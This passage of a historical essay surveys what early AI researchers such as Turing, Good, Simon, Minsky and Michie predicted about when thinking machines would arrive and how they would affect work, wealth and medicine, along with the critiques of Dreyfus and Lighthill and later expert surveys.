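# What early AI researchers predicted for society, and how their predictions shaped the debate on AI risk

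## The people, the period and the machines they knew

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to build systems with abilities associated with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning, reasoning and solving problems. From the late 1940s to the 1980s, some of the scientists who created the field also predicted what it would do to society. Some expected thinking machines to cure disease, end poverty and drudgery, or keep the peace. Others, and sometimes the same people, expected the machines to outgrow human control or replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Some of these claims passed directly into the present debate about catastrophic risk from AI, while others were forgotten until later writers came up with them again.

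These predictions are easy to misread without context. The researchers who made them worked with machines that could do very little, and many depended on sponsors who wanted to hear about progress.

### The period

A sensible starting point is 1948, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics* and Alan Turing wrote a report on intelligent machinery for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The end of the period is less clear, but many histories put a break at 1973, when James Lighthill published his critical report on British AI research. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, likewise places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. He found that few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect after that.

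But the field kept growing. The AI interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. Some of the most far-reaching predictions about humanity's future also date from these supposedly quiet years.

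The mid-1980s are a better place to end the period. By then money and excitement had moved to expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale told a panel of senior researchers that he sensed "deep unease" about inflated expectations, and he described a worst case that some colleagues already called the "AI Winter". Haigh, who recounts the panel in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM, argues that events then closely matched McDermott's worst case. At the end of 1987 the Pentagon's research agency abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle. Forecasts of human-level AI became common again only in the 1990s, and by then the field's founders were no longer the main forecasters. Muehlhauser traces many of the new forecasts to a close circle of futurists who met on internet mailing lists.

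### The people

Turing, I. J. Good and Donald Michie worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. Good, a statistician, wrote a 1965 paper on machines that surpass every human intellect. Powell (2023) recounts in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* that Michie turned to genetics and then back to computers, and that by 1972 he directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh.

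Wiener, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was that both organisms and machines can steer themselves toward a goal. Much of the early worry about automation came from Wiener, though he was never part of the AI field. Its leaders later defined the field to exclude much of cybernetics.

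Four Americans did most to found AI as a discipline. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky set up the AI group at MIT in the late 1950s, and McCarthy then started another at Stanford. Allen Newell, a mathematician, and Herbert Simon, who had trained in political science and economics, built the third centre at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. All four won the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, in the award's first ten years.

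Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec came later. Fredkin, a former Air Force pilot without a university degree, directed a large computing laboratory at MIT in the early 1970s. Moravec built robots at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon, and based his forecasts on the growth of computing power.

These people were unrepresentative of their profession. According to Muehlhauser, the great majority of early AI publications do not discuss how soon human-level machines might arrive, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason than enthusiasts to write on the subject. The speculation also predated them. In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler imagined machines supplanting people.

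### From giant brains to the Dartmouth workshop

Around 1950 a computer was a very fast calculator, but people still called it a brain. *Conjoined Twins*, Haigh's 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, describes the first popular book on computers, Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains* (1949). Berkeley defined a mechanical brain as any device that handles information, moves it between its parts and has flexible control over the order of its operations. By his definition, readers could build a brain at home, and he gave instructions for one with two light bulbs, some switching relays and two paper-tape readers.

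Turing and the later AI researchers set a higher standard for thinking, counting only what was hard to program, such as learning, forming concepts and using language. Computers in 1950 were not close to doing any of this. That year Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory, published outlines of how a computer might play chess. Turing expected educated people to take another fifty years to accept the idea of a thinking machine, and he conceded that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views.

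In 1955 McCarthy, then an assistant professor at Dartmouth College, thought a summer of concentrated work could advance the subject. He recruited Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM as co-sponsors, and together they asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month study by ten people. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) was based on the conjecture that scientists can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

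The conjecture relies on the fact that a computer with enough memory can carry out any procedure that someone has described exactly and in full. If learning, reasoning and other features of intelligence are such procedures, a complete description of them is in effect a program for an intelligent machine. The four men concluded that the main obstacle was their inability to write good enough programs, and that the speed and memory of existing computers mattered less.

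Shannon himself identified the conjecture's weak point in a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes at length. He observed that nobody could describe the brain's wiring or the operation of its parts in the required detail. A machine also runs much more slowly when it has to imitate another. So the conjecture could be true and still not help anyone build anything for a very long time.

The Dartmouth proposal listed seven research problems, including language, networks of artificial neurons, creativity and self-improvement. Its authors thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, but their joint statement does not discuss society. The predictions about work, war and the fate of humanity came from other people, or from the same authors on other occasions.

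The 1956 Dartmouth workshop was a disappointment as a scientific meeting. McCarthy and colleagues had budgeted $13,500 and received $7,500. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that some of the invited scientists never came, most of the others stayed briefly and at different times, and "there was no real joint work". Only two groups had results from programs that ran. The workshop's lasting result was the name "artificial intelligence". McCarthy chose it to "nail the flag to the mast" because he had been unhappy with many of the papers submitted to an earlier collection, for which Shannon had wanted a modest title. When McCarthy and Minsky asked for a laboratory at MIT in 1958, they met with enthusiasm, though they might have expected puzzlement.

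### Checkers, theorems and a robot in a corridor

Newell, Simon and Clifford Shaw were one of the two groups with a working program at Dartmouth. Shaw was a programmer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force had set up. Their Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. The program treated a proof as a path through a branching tree of possible steps. The tree grows too fast to search completely, so the program used heuristics, rules of thumb that save effort but can fail, to discard unpromising branches. Simon told his students that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas.

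The other working program was Arthur Samuel's at IBM, which played checkers and improved through learning. By 1959 Herbert Gelernter, also at IBM, had a program that proved theorems in geometry. These were real achievements, and around 1960 they were close to the best that AI had to offer. They were also achievements on small problems with exact rules. Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, disappointed when they tried to carry the same methods over to other situations. Shannon's verdict in 1961 was that computers found long numerical calculations easy and had unusual difficulty with pattern recognition, judgment and insight. Two years later he noted that the largest simulated nerve nets had a few thousand neurons, against the ten billion that he credited to the human brain. (The present estimate is about 86 billion.)

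By 1972 researchers had begun to combine such abilities. Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot that used both machine vision and planning, and their work on it produced a route-finding method that became standard. In 1970 a writer for *Life* magazine claimed that Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without a signal from Earth. In fact it "could barely negotiate straight corridors", according to the historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes.

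At MIT, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU answered typed English questions about coloured blocks on a simulated table. It could work out what a pronoun referred to and point out when a question was ambiguous. Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted its most famous conversation and that the program never worked reliably, even in its world of blocks. Dendral, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory data, was more useful. After almost ten years of development, it rivalled expert chemists on certain classes of compounds.

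A scientist who spoke in 1972 of machines surpassing human genius was therefore reasoning from a robot that moved along corridors and a program that moved simulated blocks on a table. This is a good reason to distrust the dates such scientists gave. It is a weaker reason to doubt their other claims, which seldom depended on what the machines of the day could do. Those claims rested on the general argument behind the Dartmouth conjecture, which a clumsy robot neither supports nor refutes.

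### Who paid, and what the promises were for

AI research began with private money and grew with military funding. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces the spending. The Air Force paid for almost all of the work on the Logic Theorist through RAND and also funded the computer it ran on. IBM lost interest in AI around 1960. Funding grew sharply after the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for information processing in 1962. Project MAC, the MIT laboratory that Fredkin later directed, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. That was about $770,000 a year, roughly a hundred times the Dartmouth grant.

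Public promises mattered so much, according to Haigh, because AI researchers depended on persuading a handful of rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. A few laboratories did most of the work, they needed the largest and most expensive computers, and for decades they produced little that a company could sell. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, made a similar point in 1982, saying that when funding was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The press then exaggerated further. The National Research Council describes how researchers' bold visions had grown into excessive claims by the time they reached the public.

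Money explains only part of the optimism, though. The boldest forecasts came in the years when ARPA gave grants to favoured laboratories without formal competition or any commitment to specific results. Pressure to show military usefulness grew after 1969, when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research of "direct and apparent" military use, but by then many researchers were becoming more careful. The quick successes of the 1950s probably did as much as the sponsors to convince the founders that the rest would follow. The need for grants is also a poor explanation for warnings that the machines might get out of control.

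### Terms, and three kinds of statement

British researchers of the 1960s and 1970s often called their subject machine intelligence, and many of them used the term to mean machines with intelligence comparable to a human's. Other terms came into use over several decades. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) traces the main ones from Good's paper to the present.

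| Term | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine | A machine that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities | Good, 1965 |
| Superintelligence | Roughly the same thing; now the usual word | The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition |
| Intelligence explosion | Rapid growth in ability once machines can design better machines | Good |
| Singularity | The point after which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us | John von Neumann used the word in the 1950s; Vernor Vinge made it popular in 1993 |
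| Loss of control | People can no longer direct, correct or stop the machines they built | General use |
| Succession | Machines replace humans as the leading form of intelligence, whether people fear this or welcome it | General use |
| Existential risk | A risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential | Bostrom, 2002 |

The word "prediction" also causes confusion because it covers at least three kinds of claim. An arrival forecast gives a time by which machines will reach a stated level of ability. An impact forecast describes how such machines will affect society. A claim about stakes concerns who could gain or lose what, and on what scale.

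Suppose an engineer in 1960 predicts that by 1980 a machine will be able to run the national power grid without human help. This is an arrival forecast, and anyone can check it in 1980. The engineer adds that once the machine runs the grid, electricity will cost half as much and the grid's engineers will lose their jobs. This is an impact forecast. It may prove true even if the machine comes forty years late, or false even if it comes on time, because prices and jobs also depend on what companies and governments decide. The engineer also says that if the grid then fails in winter, forty million people will go without heat. This is a claim about stakes. It gives the size of a possible loss but not its probability, so it can be correct even if the grid never fails.

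In October 1964, Gilbert Burck reported on AI research in *Fortune* magazine, in an article that Kahn (2024) revisits in *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*. Burck reported the researchers' belief that an era of intelligent problem-solving machines was close, and also found fears of mass unemployment and even the end of human civilization. He guessed that within about twenty years computers would produce popular tunes more cheaply than professional songwriters. Kahn reckons that he was wrong about the date by a factor of at least three. Artists and film-makers are now arguing again about whether AI will put them out of work.

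## Forecasts of when thinking machines would arrive

A claim about what people could gain or lose from intelligent machines becomes urgent only when it comes with a date. Later generations, who will know more, can deal with machines that are two centuries away. But if the machines are fifteen years away and the necessary laws or safeguards take twenty years to prepare, that work should have started five years ago.

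Early computer scientists used forecasts of thinking machines both to make plans and to set worries aside. In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider based a plan on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He reckoned that this left five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers and fifteen years to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. In a 1963 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon considered what to do if machines became smarter than people and started to take over. He set the question aside, saying that the problem was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

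### What the founders forecast

In 1950 Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play his imitation game so well that "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions, which meant the machine would fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. No program had done so by 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported five-minute tests in which each interrogator talked to a person and a program side by side. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona.

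Simon announced the best-known dated predictions in a 1957 talk, which he and Newell published the following year. They predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition", would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. By then, most theories in psychology would also take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Simon also said, without giving a deadline by which to judge the claim, that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

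In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", and he repeated the claim in a 1965 book. Muehlhauser doubts that this was a forecast of human-level AI, because Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. But people can have a comparative advantage without being better than machines at anything. Suppose a machine types a hundred letters while a person types one, and digs two gardens while a person digs one. An owner with only a few machines should use them for typing and leave the digging to people. Simon could therefore believe both that machines would be able to do any work and that people would still have jobs. His view of comparative advantage moderates his forecast of how machines would affect society, but does little to weaken his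 forecast of when they would arrive.

Good gave four dates in eleven years. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he guessed 1978 for a machine with the latent intelligence of "the baby Newton". People would educate this machine and then ask it to design a better one. He estimated its cost at about $500 million, within a range of $50 million to $5 billion. The estimate was high because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, but he conceded that it might be too high because electronic components would run about a million times as fast as neurons.

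Good prefaced the date with "For what it is worth" and wrote that, if he was wrong, people might have to settle for machines with a little intelligence and an immense memory. These would retrieve information, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the output would seem "uninspired by gifted human standards". This is a fair description of the language systems of the early 2020s, and a closer one than anything he gave a date for. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. In 1970 he moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years, which put the machine 24 years away, compared with sixteen in his 1962 forecast.

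Minsky was vaguer about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" (he died in 2016). In 1967 he was convinced that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach, who quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". According to the quotation, the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach added that other researchers thought this wishful and estimated fifteen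 years. Minsky denied the quotation at once, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called it "made up". The article also gets Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Bertram Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach at Stanford, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that his group never demonstrated the robot Shakey for Darrach.

Minsky recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine was anywhere from four to four hundred years away. Muehlhauser could not trace Minsky's endorsement of that range further back than 1981, or McCarthy's version of it further back than 1977, so these statements are weak evidence of what either man believed in 1970. Minsky's denial is better evidence because he made it at the time.

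| Forecast | Deadline | Result | Met later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a machine passes for human in three of ten short tests | About 2000 | Missed | Yes, by 2025 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: world chess champion | 1967 | Missed | Yes, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov |
| Simon and Newell: important new theorem | 1967 | Missed | Arguably in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem that people had posed in the 1930s |
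| Simon and Newell: music of aesthetic value | 1967 | Too vague to score | They did not say which critics, or how many |
| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories as programs | 1967 | Missed | No |
| Simon, 1960 and 1965: any work a man can do | 1980 or 1985 | Missed | No; much manual work remains out of reach |
| Good, 1962: a machine that sets off explosive progress in science | 1978 | Missed | Not on the scale he described |
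| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | The 1990s, if a generation is 25 to 30 years | Missed | Too vague to score |
| *Life*, 1970: average human intelligence (attribution disputed) | 1973 to 1978 | Missed | In part: programs can discuss Shakespeare, but greasing a car is harder |

### Why the dates came out too early

One cause was that the first AI researchers expected the principles behind great chess to underlie all intelligent behaviour, as Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled in a passage Muehlhauser quotes. On that view, a thinking machine was about as far off as a champion chess program, and chess programs were already improving.

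The founders also had good reason to trust their judgement. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) reconstruct how the prospects looked to the men who wrote the Dartmouth proposal in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. These men had a record of taking hard problems, building simple models of them and turning the models into working machines. Computers already did calculations that only very able people could do, and nothing suggested that understanding an English sentence would be harder. Researchers had yet to discover what was later called Moravec's paradox, that high-level reasoning needs relatively little computation while the perception and movement that people find effortless need a great deal.

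By the early 1970s researchers were learning from their own failures that everyday skills are hard to program. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, observed that, unlike in chess, everyone is a grandmaster at finding their way about and handling objects, and that people mistake these skills for simple ones because they have forgotten their lifetime of practice. He compared the Apollo guidance computer, which took a spacecraft to the Moon and back, with a machine that had to walk to the tobacconist. A few equations described everything the Apollo computer had to deal with, so engineers could prepare a routine for every likely situation. On the way to the tobacconist the stairs might be blocked or the door locked, and nobody could list all the possibilities in advance.

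Michie was still optimistic. He listed seven abilities that a minimal general system would need, such as making plans, recovering when a plan failed and learning from past results. Each already existed in some experimental program, and he thought primitive systems with all seven were "not very far off". The least understood was inductive generalisation, the ability to draw general lessons from particular cases, which he considered central to intelligence. He treated how long it would take to get from such a system to near-human ability as a separate question.

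### What the wider field expected

All the forecasts in the table came from people who chose to make them in public. A poll from 1972 gives a better idea of what their colleagues thought. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, and Michie published the results in *Nature* in February 1973. One question was how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level.

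The counts appear in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post on behalf of Kaj Sotala. Nobody answered five years. One person answered ten, 16 answered twenty, 20 answered fifty and 26 answered more than fifty, which makes 63 replies. The middle reply was fifty years, or 2022. (About half of those who answered a separate question on an eventual machine takeover called the risk negligible.)

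AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, notes that Michie wrote almost nothing about the poll's method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The page also says almost all respondents expected to wait more than twenty years, but the counts show that 17 of the 63 said twenty years or less. Respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years had to round up or down. Nobody seems to have asked them how confident they were. Michie warned that there was no objective basis for such predictions and that he could only record samples of opinion.

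Even so, the poll is hard to reconcile with the field's reputation for wild optimism. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that the median answer of fifty years was longer than the thirty to forty years that respondents gave in most later surveys. Her comparison set of dated predictions had only eleven others from before 1980, and she argued that if the 63 scientists disagreed with the famous forecasters, the famous forecasters were the outliers. She also noted that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong in 2015. By 2022 the fifty-year answers had been, because no system had reached general adult human level. Only the 26 people who said more than fifty years, about 41%, had not been proved wrong.

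The other survey of the time was about products. Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler of Lockheed, with Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum of the Stanford Research Institute, presented it at the 1973 International Joint Conference on AI in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They used the Delphi method, which RAND had invented for long-range forecasting. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. The researchers divided AI into areas and imagined products that might come out of progress in each. They then asked experts when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be sold commercially, and whether its applications and effects were possible and desirable.

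This design was better than a single question about human-level intelligence because it could show which part of a forecast was wrong. An expert can be right about a prototype but wrong about the market, or right about both but wrong about whether anyone will welcome the result. The four men thought machines were "still remote" from anything as complex as human thought, but they considered the study necessary because computer applications were already gaining influence over human affairs.

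### Dreyfus, Lighthill and the replies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial early case against the optimists in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for RAND. He identified a repeating cycle in which an early success led to grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He argued that the difficulties would continue because people recognise objects and understand sentences largely through unconscious processes and a sense of context, which programs that manipulated explicit symbols lacked.

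Michie reprinted a pair of sentences by Winograd that illustrate the problem with context. In one, city councillors refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". In the other, they refuse it "because they advocated revolution". Any reader knows that "they" means the councillors in the first sentence and the women in the second, but only by knowing how councils and protesters behave, since the grammar is the same in both. Michie accepted that such knowledge covers almost every part of social and political life. By 1973, Michie, a leading AI researcher, agreed with Dreyfus about the difficulty, though not about what followed from it.

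Dreyfus concluded that digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that nobody at the time could work directly towards building intelligent ones. Armstrong and colleagues call his analysis "astoundingly prescient" but count this conclusion as his main error, since digital computers went on to beat everyone at chess and translate most passages intelligibly. They think he pushed a sound criticism of 1960s programs too far. Muehlhauser, who expected to side with Dreyfus's critics until he read the report, also found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He adds that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time.

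AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus, and according to Muehlhauser they often misrepresented him when they did reply. In 1967 a chess program from MIT beat him, which delighted people in the field. The game counted against his low opinion of chess programs, but it had no bearing on his arguments about language and context. In 1968 Seymour Papert of MIT answered the report with a memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". The historian Daniel Crevier thought that researchers might have acted on some of Dreyfus's comments much earlier if he had put them less aggressively.

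Lighthill's objection carried more weight because the Science Research Council, which funded university science in Britain, had commissioned his survey of AI. He sorted the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain, and a bridge between the two that consisted largely of robot building. He thought the bridge was justified only if it connected the other two, and that it had failed to do so. He blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, in which possibilities multiply until no computer can check them all. With thirty options at each step, there are about 590 trillion possible ten-step plans. A program that solves a toy problem can therefore fail on a slightly larger one.

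The council published the survey in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), together with comments by Stuart Sutherland, Roger Needham, Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Michie. McCarthy objected to Lighthill's classification itself. He replied that almost everyone in AI thought the relation between problems and methods of solving them could be studied as a subject in its own right, apart from both applications and brains. Lighthill's classification left no place for that subject, and Lighthill had given no argument for the classification.

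In his *Nature* article, Michie set out researchers' more practical answer to the combinatorial explosion, which he called their "natural enemy". He argued that stored knowledge could defeat it. Dendral, the chemistry program at Stanford, had to identify one compound whose formula allowed 11,428,365 possible structures. Knowledge of chemical stability and data from one laboratory instrument cut these to 22,366, and data from a second instrument left one.

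McCarthy had devised a puzzle that illustrates the same point. Two opposite corners are removed from a chequerboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. Trial and error doesn't show whether this can be done, but each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners are the same colour, so the task is impossible. Michie admitted that people had to supply such insights because no program could yet find them. His answer therefore met Lighthill's objection for narrow problems, where experts could write the knowledge down, but not for general intelligence. Funding followed the same division. Britain ended support for AI research in all but two universities, and in the 1980s another official report, the Alvey report, led it to restore the funding during the boom in expert systems.

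### Whether failed dates discredit later warnings

People who doubt present warnings about AI often appeal to this history. They argue that early experts confidently predicted thinking machines that did not come, so today's experts deserve little weight when they again predict powerful machines and add that these may be dangerous. The argument relies on the claims that early experts as a group were wrong, and that people who are wrong about when something will happen are also wrong about what it will do.

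The claim that experts as a group were optimistic is only partly true. Muehlhauser found that some of the most prominent founders were optimistic, but that Simon and Minsky failed to persuade most other people. In a 1961 discussion, Minsky thought it possible that the IBM 704, a mid-1950s computer, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it only had more memory. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories who admitted he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Shannon's published remarks were closer to Pierce's view than to Minsky's. Muehlhauser guesses that someone who had studied the field for a week or more in the 1960s would have agreed with Shannon and Pierce.

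Armstrong and colleagues provide the best evidence for distrusting predicted dates in general. Their database contained 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 included a date. More than a third of those 95 placed AI between 15 and 25 years after the prediction, and forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern as those whose dates had not yet passed. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for expert predictions and 27 for non-expert ones, so expertise made no visible difference to the spread. They found no sign of the popularly suspected tendency for forecasters to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

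The database is not a fair sample of opinion. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with AI risk, assembled it, and Muehlhauser points out that many entries come from people close to the institute. Only five of the 65 individual forecasts he sorted came from the earliest AI scientists.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect these forecasts to be inaccurate. According to Armstrong and colleagues, experts judge well when they face similar cases repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI may wait decades to find out, and it will arrive only once. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish progress that needs only sustained work from progress that needs new ideas. A project manager can estimate how long the first kind will take, but nobody knows how to predict when a new idea will come.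 McCarthy made the same distinction in 1977, when he said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and put the wait at five to 500 years.

But this evidence is as much a reason to doubt late dates as early ones. If experts cannot predict when AI will arrive, a confident forecast of fifty years deserves no more trust than a confident forecast of fifteen. The reasonable response is to consider a wide range of dates, including some near ones.

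The inference from wrong dates to wrong consequences is even weaker, because a forecast of a machine's impact can come true even if the machine arrives late. Good's machine did not arrive in 1978, but that does not test his forecast of what it would do.

A missed date can still count against a claim about consequences when both rest on the same assumption. Good thought that once engineers could build a machine with a baby's latent intelligence, they could reach Newton's level at a small further expense. That assumption led him to predict both an early date and explosive progress afterwards, so if it is false, both forecasts are weaker. The founders were similarly wrong about both when a computer would beat the world chess champion and what that would mean. Deep Blue did it thirty years late and could do little except play chess. Each early claim about consequences has to be judged on its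 own argument, and some of them fail.

Experts have recently had to move some of their predicted dates earlier. Shannon warned in 1963 that people extrapolate in straight lines while technology tends to grow exponentially, so prophecies are usually "far too conservative". His warning fits the past few years rather well, though it was poor advice about the 1960s. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers who had answered an earlier survey gave new estimates, and their date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The panel was small and the change was not statistically significant. In the same survey, the dates for several near-term milestones moved earlier.

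More than 2,700 AI researchers surveyed in late 2023 estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. For the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the gap of almost seventy years suggests that respondents had no settled date in mind.

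Researchers can worry about the consequences of advanced AI without expecting it soon. In the 2023 survey, respondents' combined forecast was that machines able to beat people at every task were more than two decades away. Yet between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

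## Promises to end disease, poverty and work

Good guessed in a 1962 essay that an intelligent machine would arrive in 1978. Once it had designed a better successor, he expected an "explosive" development in science, far faster than ever before. Medicine would make "giant strides every month", and human researchers might play only a minor part.

Good assumed without argument that the machines would eliminate disease. He expected this to lead to overpopulation, and he expected the efficient robots that the machines designed to leave many people without work. The machines would therefore have to suggest political and economic remedies to make up for "the problems created by their own existence". He thought this could succeed if the suggestions were sensible and came in boxes that looked impressive enough.

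Overpopulation was a natural worry in 1962, when the world's population was growing by about 2% a year. Death rates kept falling after that, but birth rates fell too, partly because parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Good had left out this effect, and population growth is now below 1% a year.

The next piece in the same volume, which Good edited, was about unemployment. Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of pattern recognition who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, wrote that being unemployed was "a harder job than most" and that society should pay for it accordingly. If the pay was high enough, he thought, people would willingly give up half of it to have a job.

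### Plenty, and who would own it

Good's essay does not mention poverty, and the promise of plenty came from other people. He did think that linked machines might lead to world government.

Simon treated automation as a continuation of ordinary economic growth. In *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), he discussed its long-term effects on the economy as well as its uses in offices and factories. He expected the average American family's income to reach $14,000 a year by 1986 and $28,000 by 2006, in mid-1960s dollars. Doubling every twenty years means growing by about 3.5% a year, which is good but not extraordinary. This is hard to reconcile with his other forecast in the book, that machines would be capable of any human work by 1985. If machines could do everything that workers do, output should grow much faster than before. The average American family's income in 2006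 was roughly half of what Simon had expected.

In *Technology for Improving Productivity* (1979), McCarthy called America the richest country in the world but poor by the standards of a century later. He wrote that many people worked very long hours for low wages and that the country could not afford to rebuild obsolete housing. He imagined that families might one day routinely buy a plot and scrap the house on it.

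Neither forecast includes a way for people without jobs or savings to get a share. James Albus, who led robotics research at the US National Bureau of Standards, made this problem his main subject. He first wrote about it in *The Economics of the Robot Revolution* (1975), an article for the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, and then in a book, *Peoples' capitalism* (1976). A fully automated factory pays no wages, so its income goes to its owners. Albus wanted everyone to be an owner, so he proposed a public investment fund that would borrow from the central bank, invest in automated industry and pay the profits to every adult as a dividend.

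If the fund borrows $10,000 for each adult at 5% interest and earns 10%, each adult receives $500 a year. To pay everyone $10,000 a year at the same rates, the fund would have to invest $200,000 per person. The plan could therefore replace wages only after the fund had built up enormous capital, or if robots earned far more than ordinary investments do. It would do little for a welder who lost his job in its first year. Albus kept working on the idea until he died in 2011. According to iUniverse Reviews' *Path to a Better World* (2013), he proposed in his last book that the government give individuals credit and require them to invest it in capital assets.

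By the 1980s such plans were familiar enough that computer scientists had begun to question them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1988), Richard Rosenberg of the University of British Columbia named Albus and Nils Nilsson as AI researchers who had projected a society without poverty. He asked how such a society would distribute wealth without wages, what would replace regular work, and how politics would respond. He also observed that protecting workers is not usually employers' main reason for changing how people work.

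Michie wrote *The Creative Computer* (1984) with the journalist Rory Johnston. According to David Guest's review in *Personal Computer News*, its central question was whether computers can ever put out more than the sum of what they take in. This matters for medicine because a machine that can only repeat what doctors have told it may spread existing treatments, but it will not find new ones. There was already some evidence that machines could do more. In 1980 two researchers in Illinois had a program work out its own rules for diagnosing soybean diseases from a few hundred examples, and its rules diagnosed the diseases correctly more often than those of the plant pathologist who had helped them.

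### Was intelligence the missing ingredient?

The researchers who made these promises seldom spelled out the argument behind them. It has to rest on roughly three claims: disease and poverty persist because people have not been clever enough to end them, engineers can manufacture intelligence, and the resulting discoveries will reach the people who need them. The argument fails if any of these claims is false.

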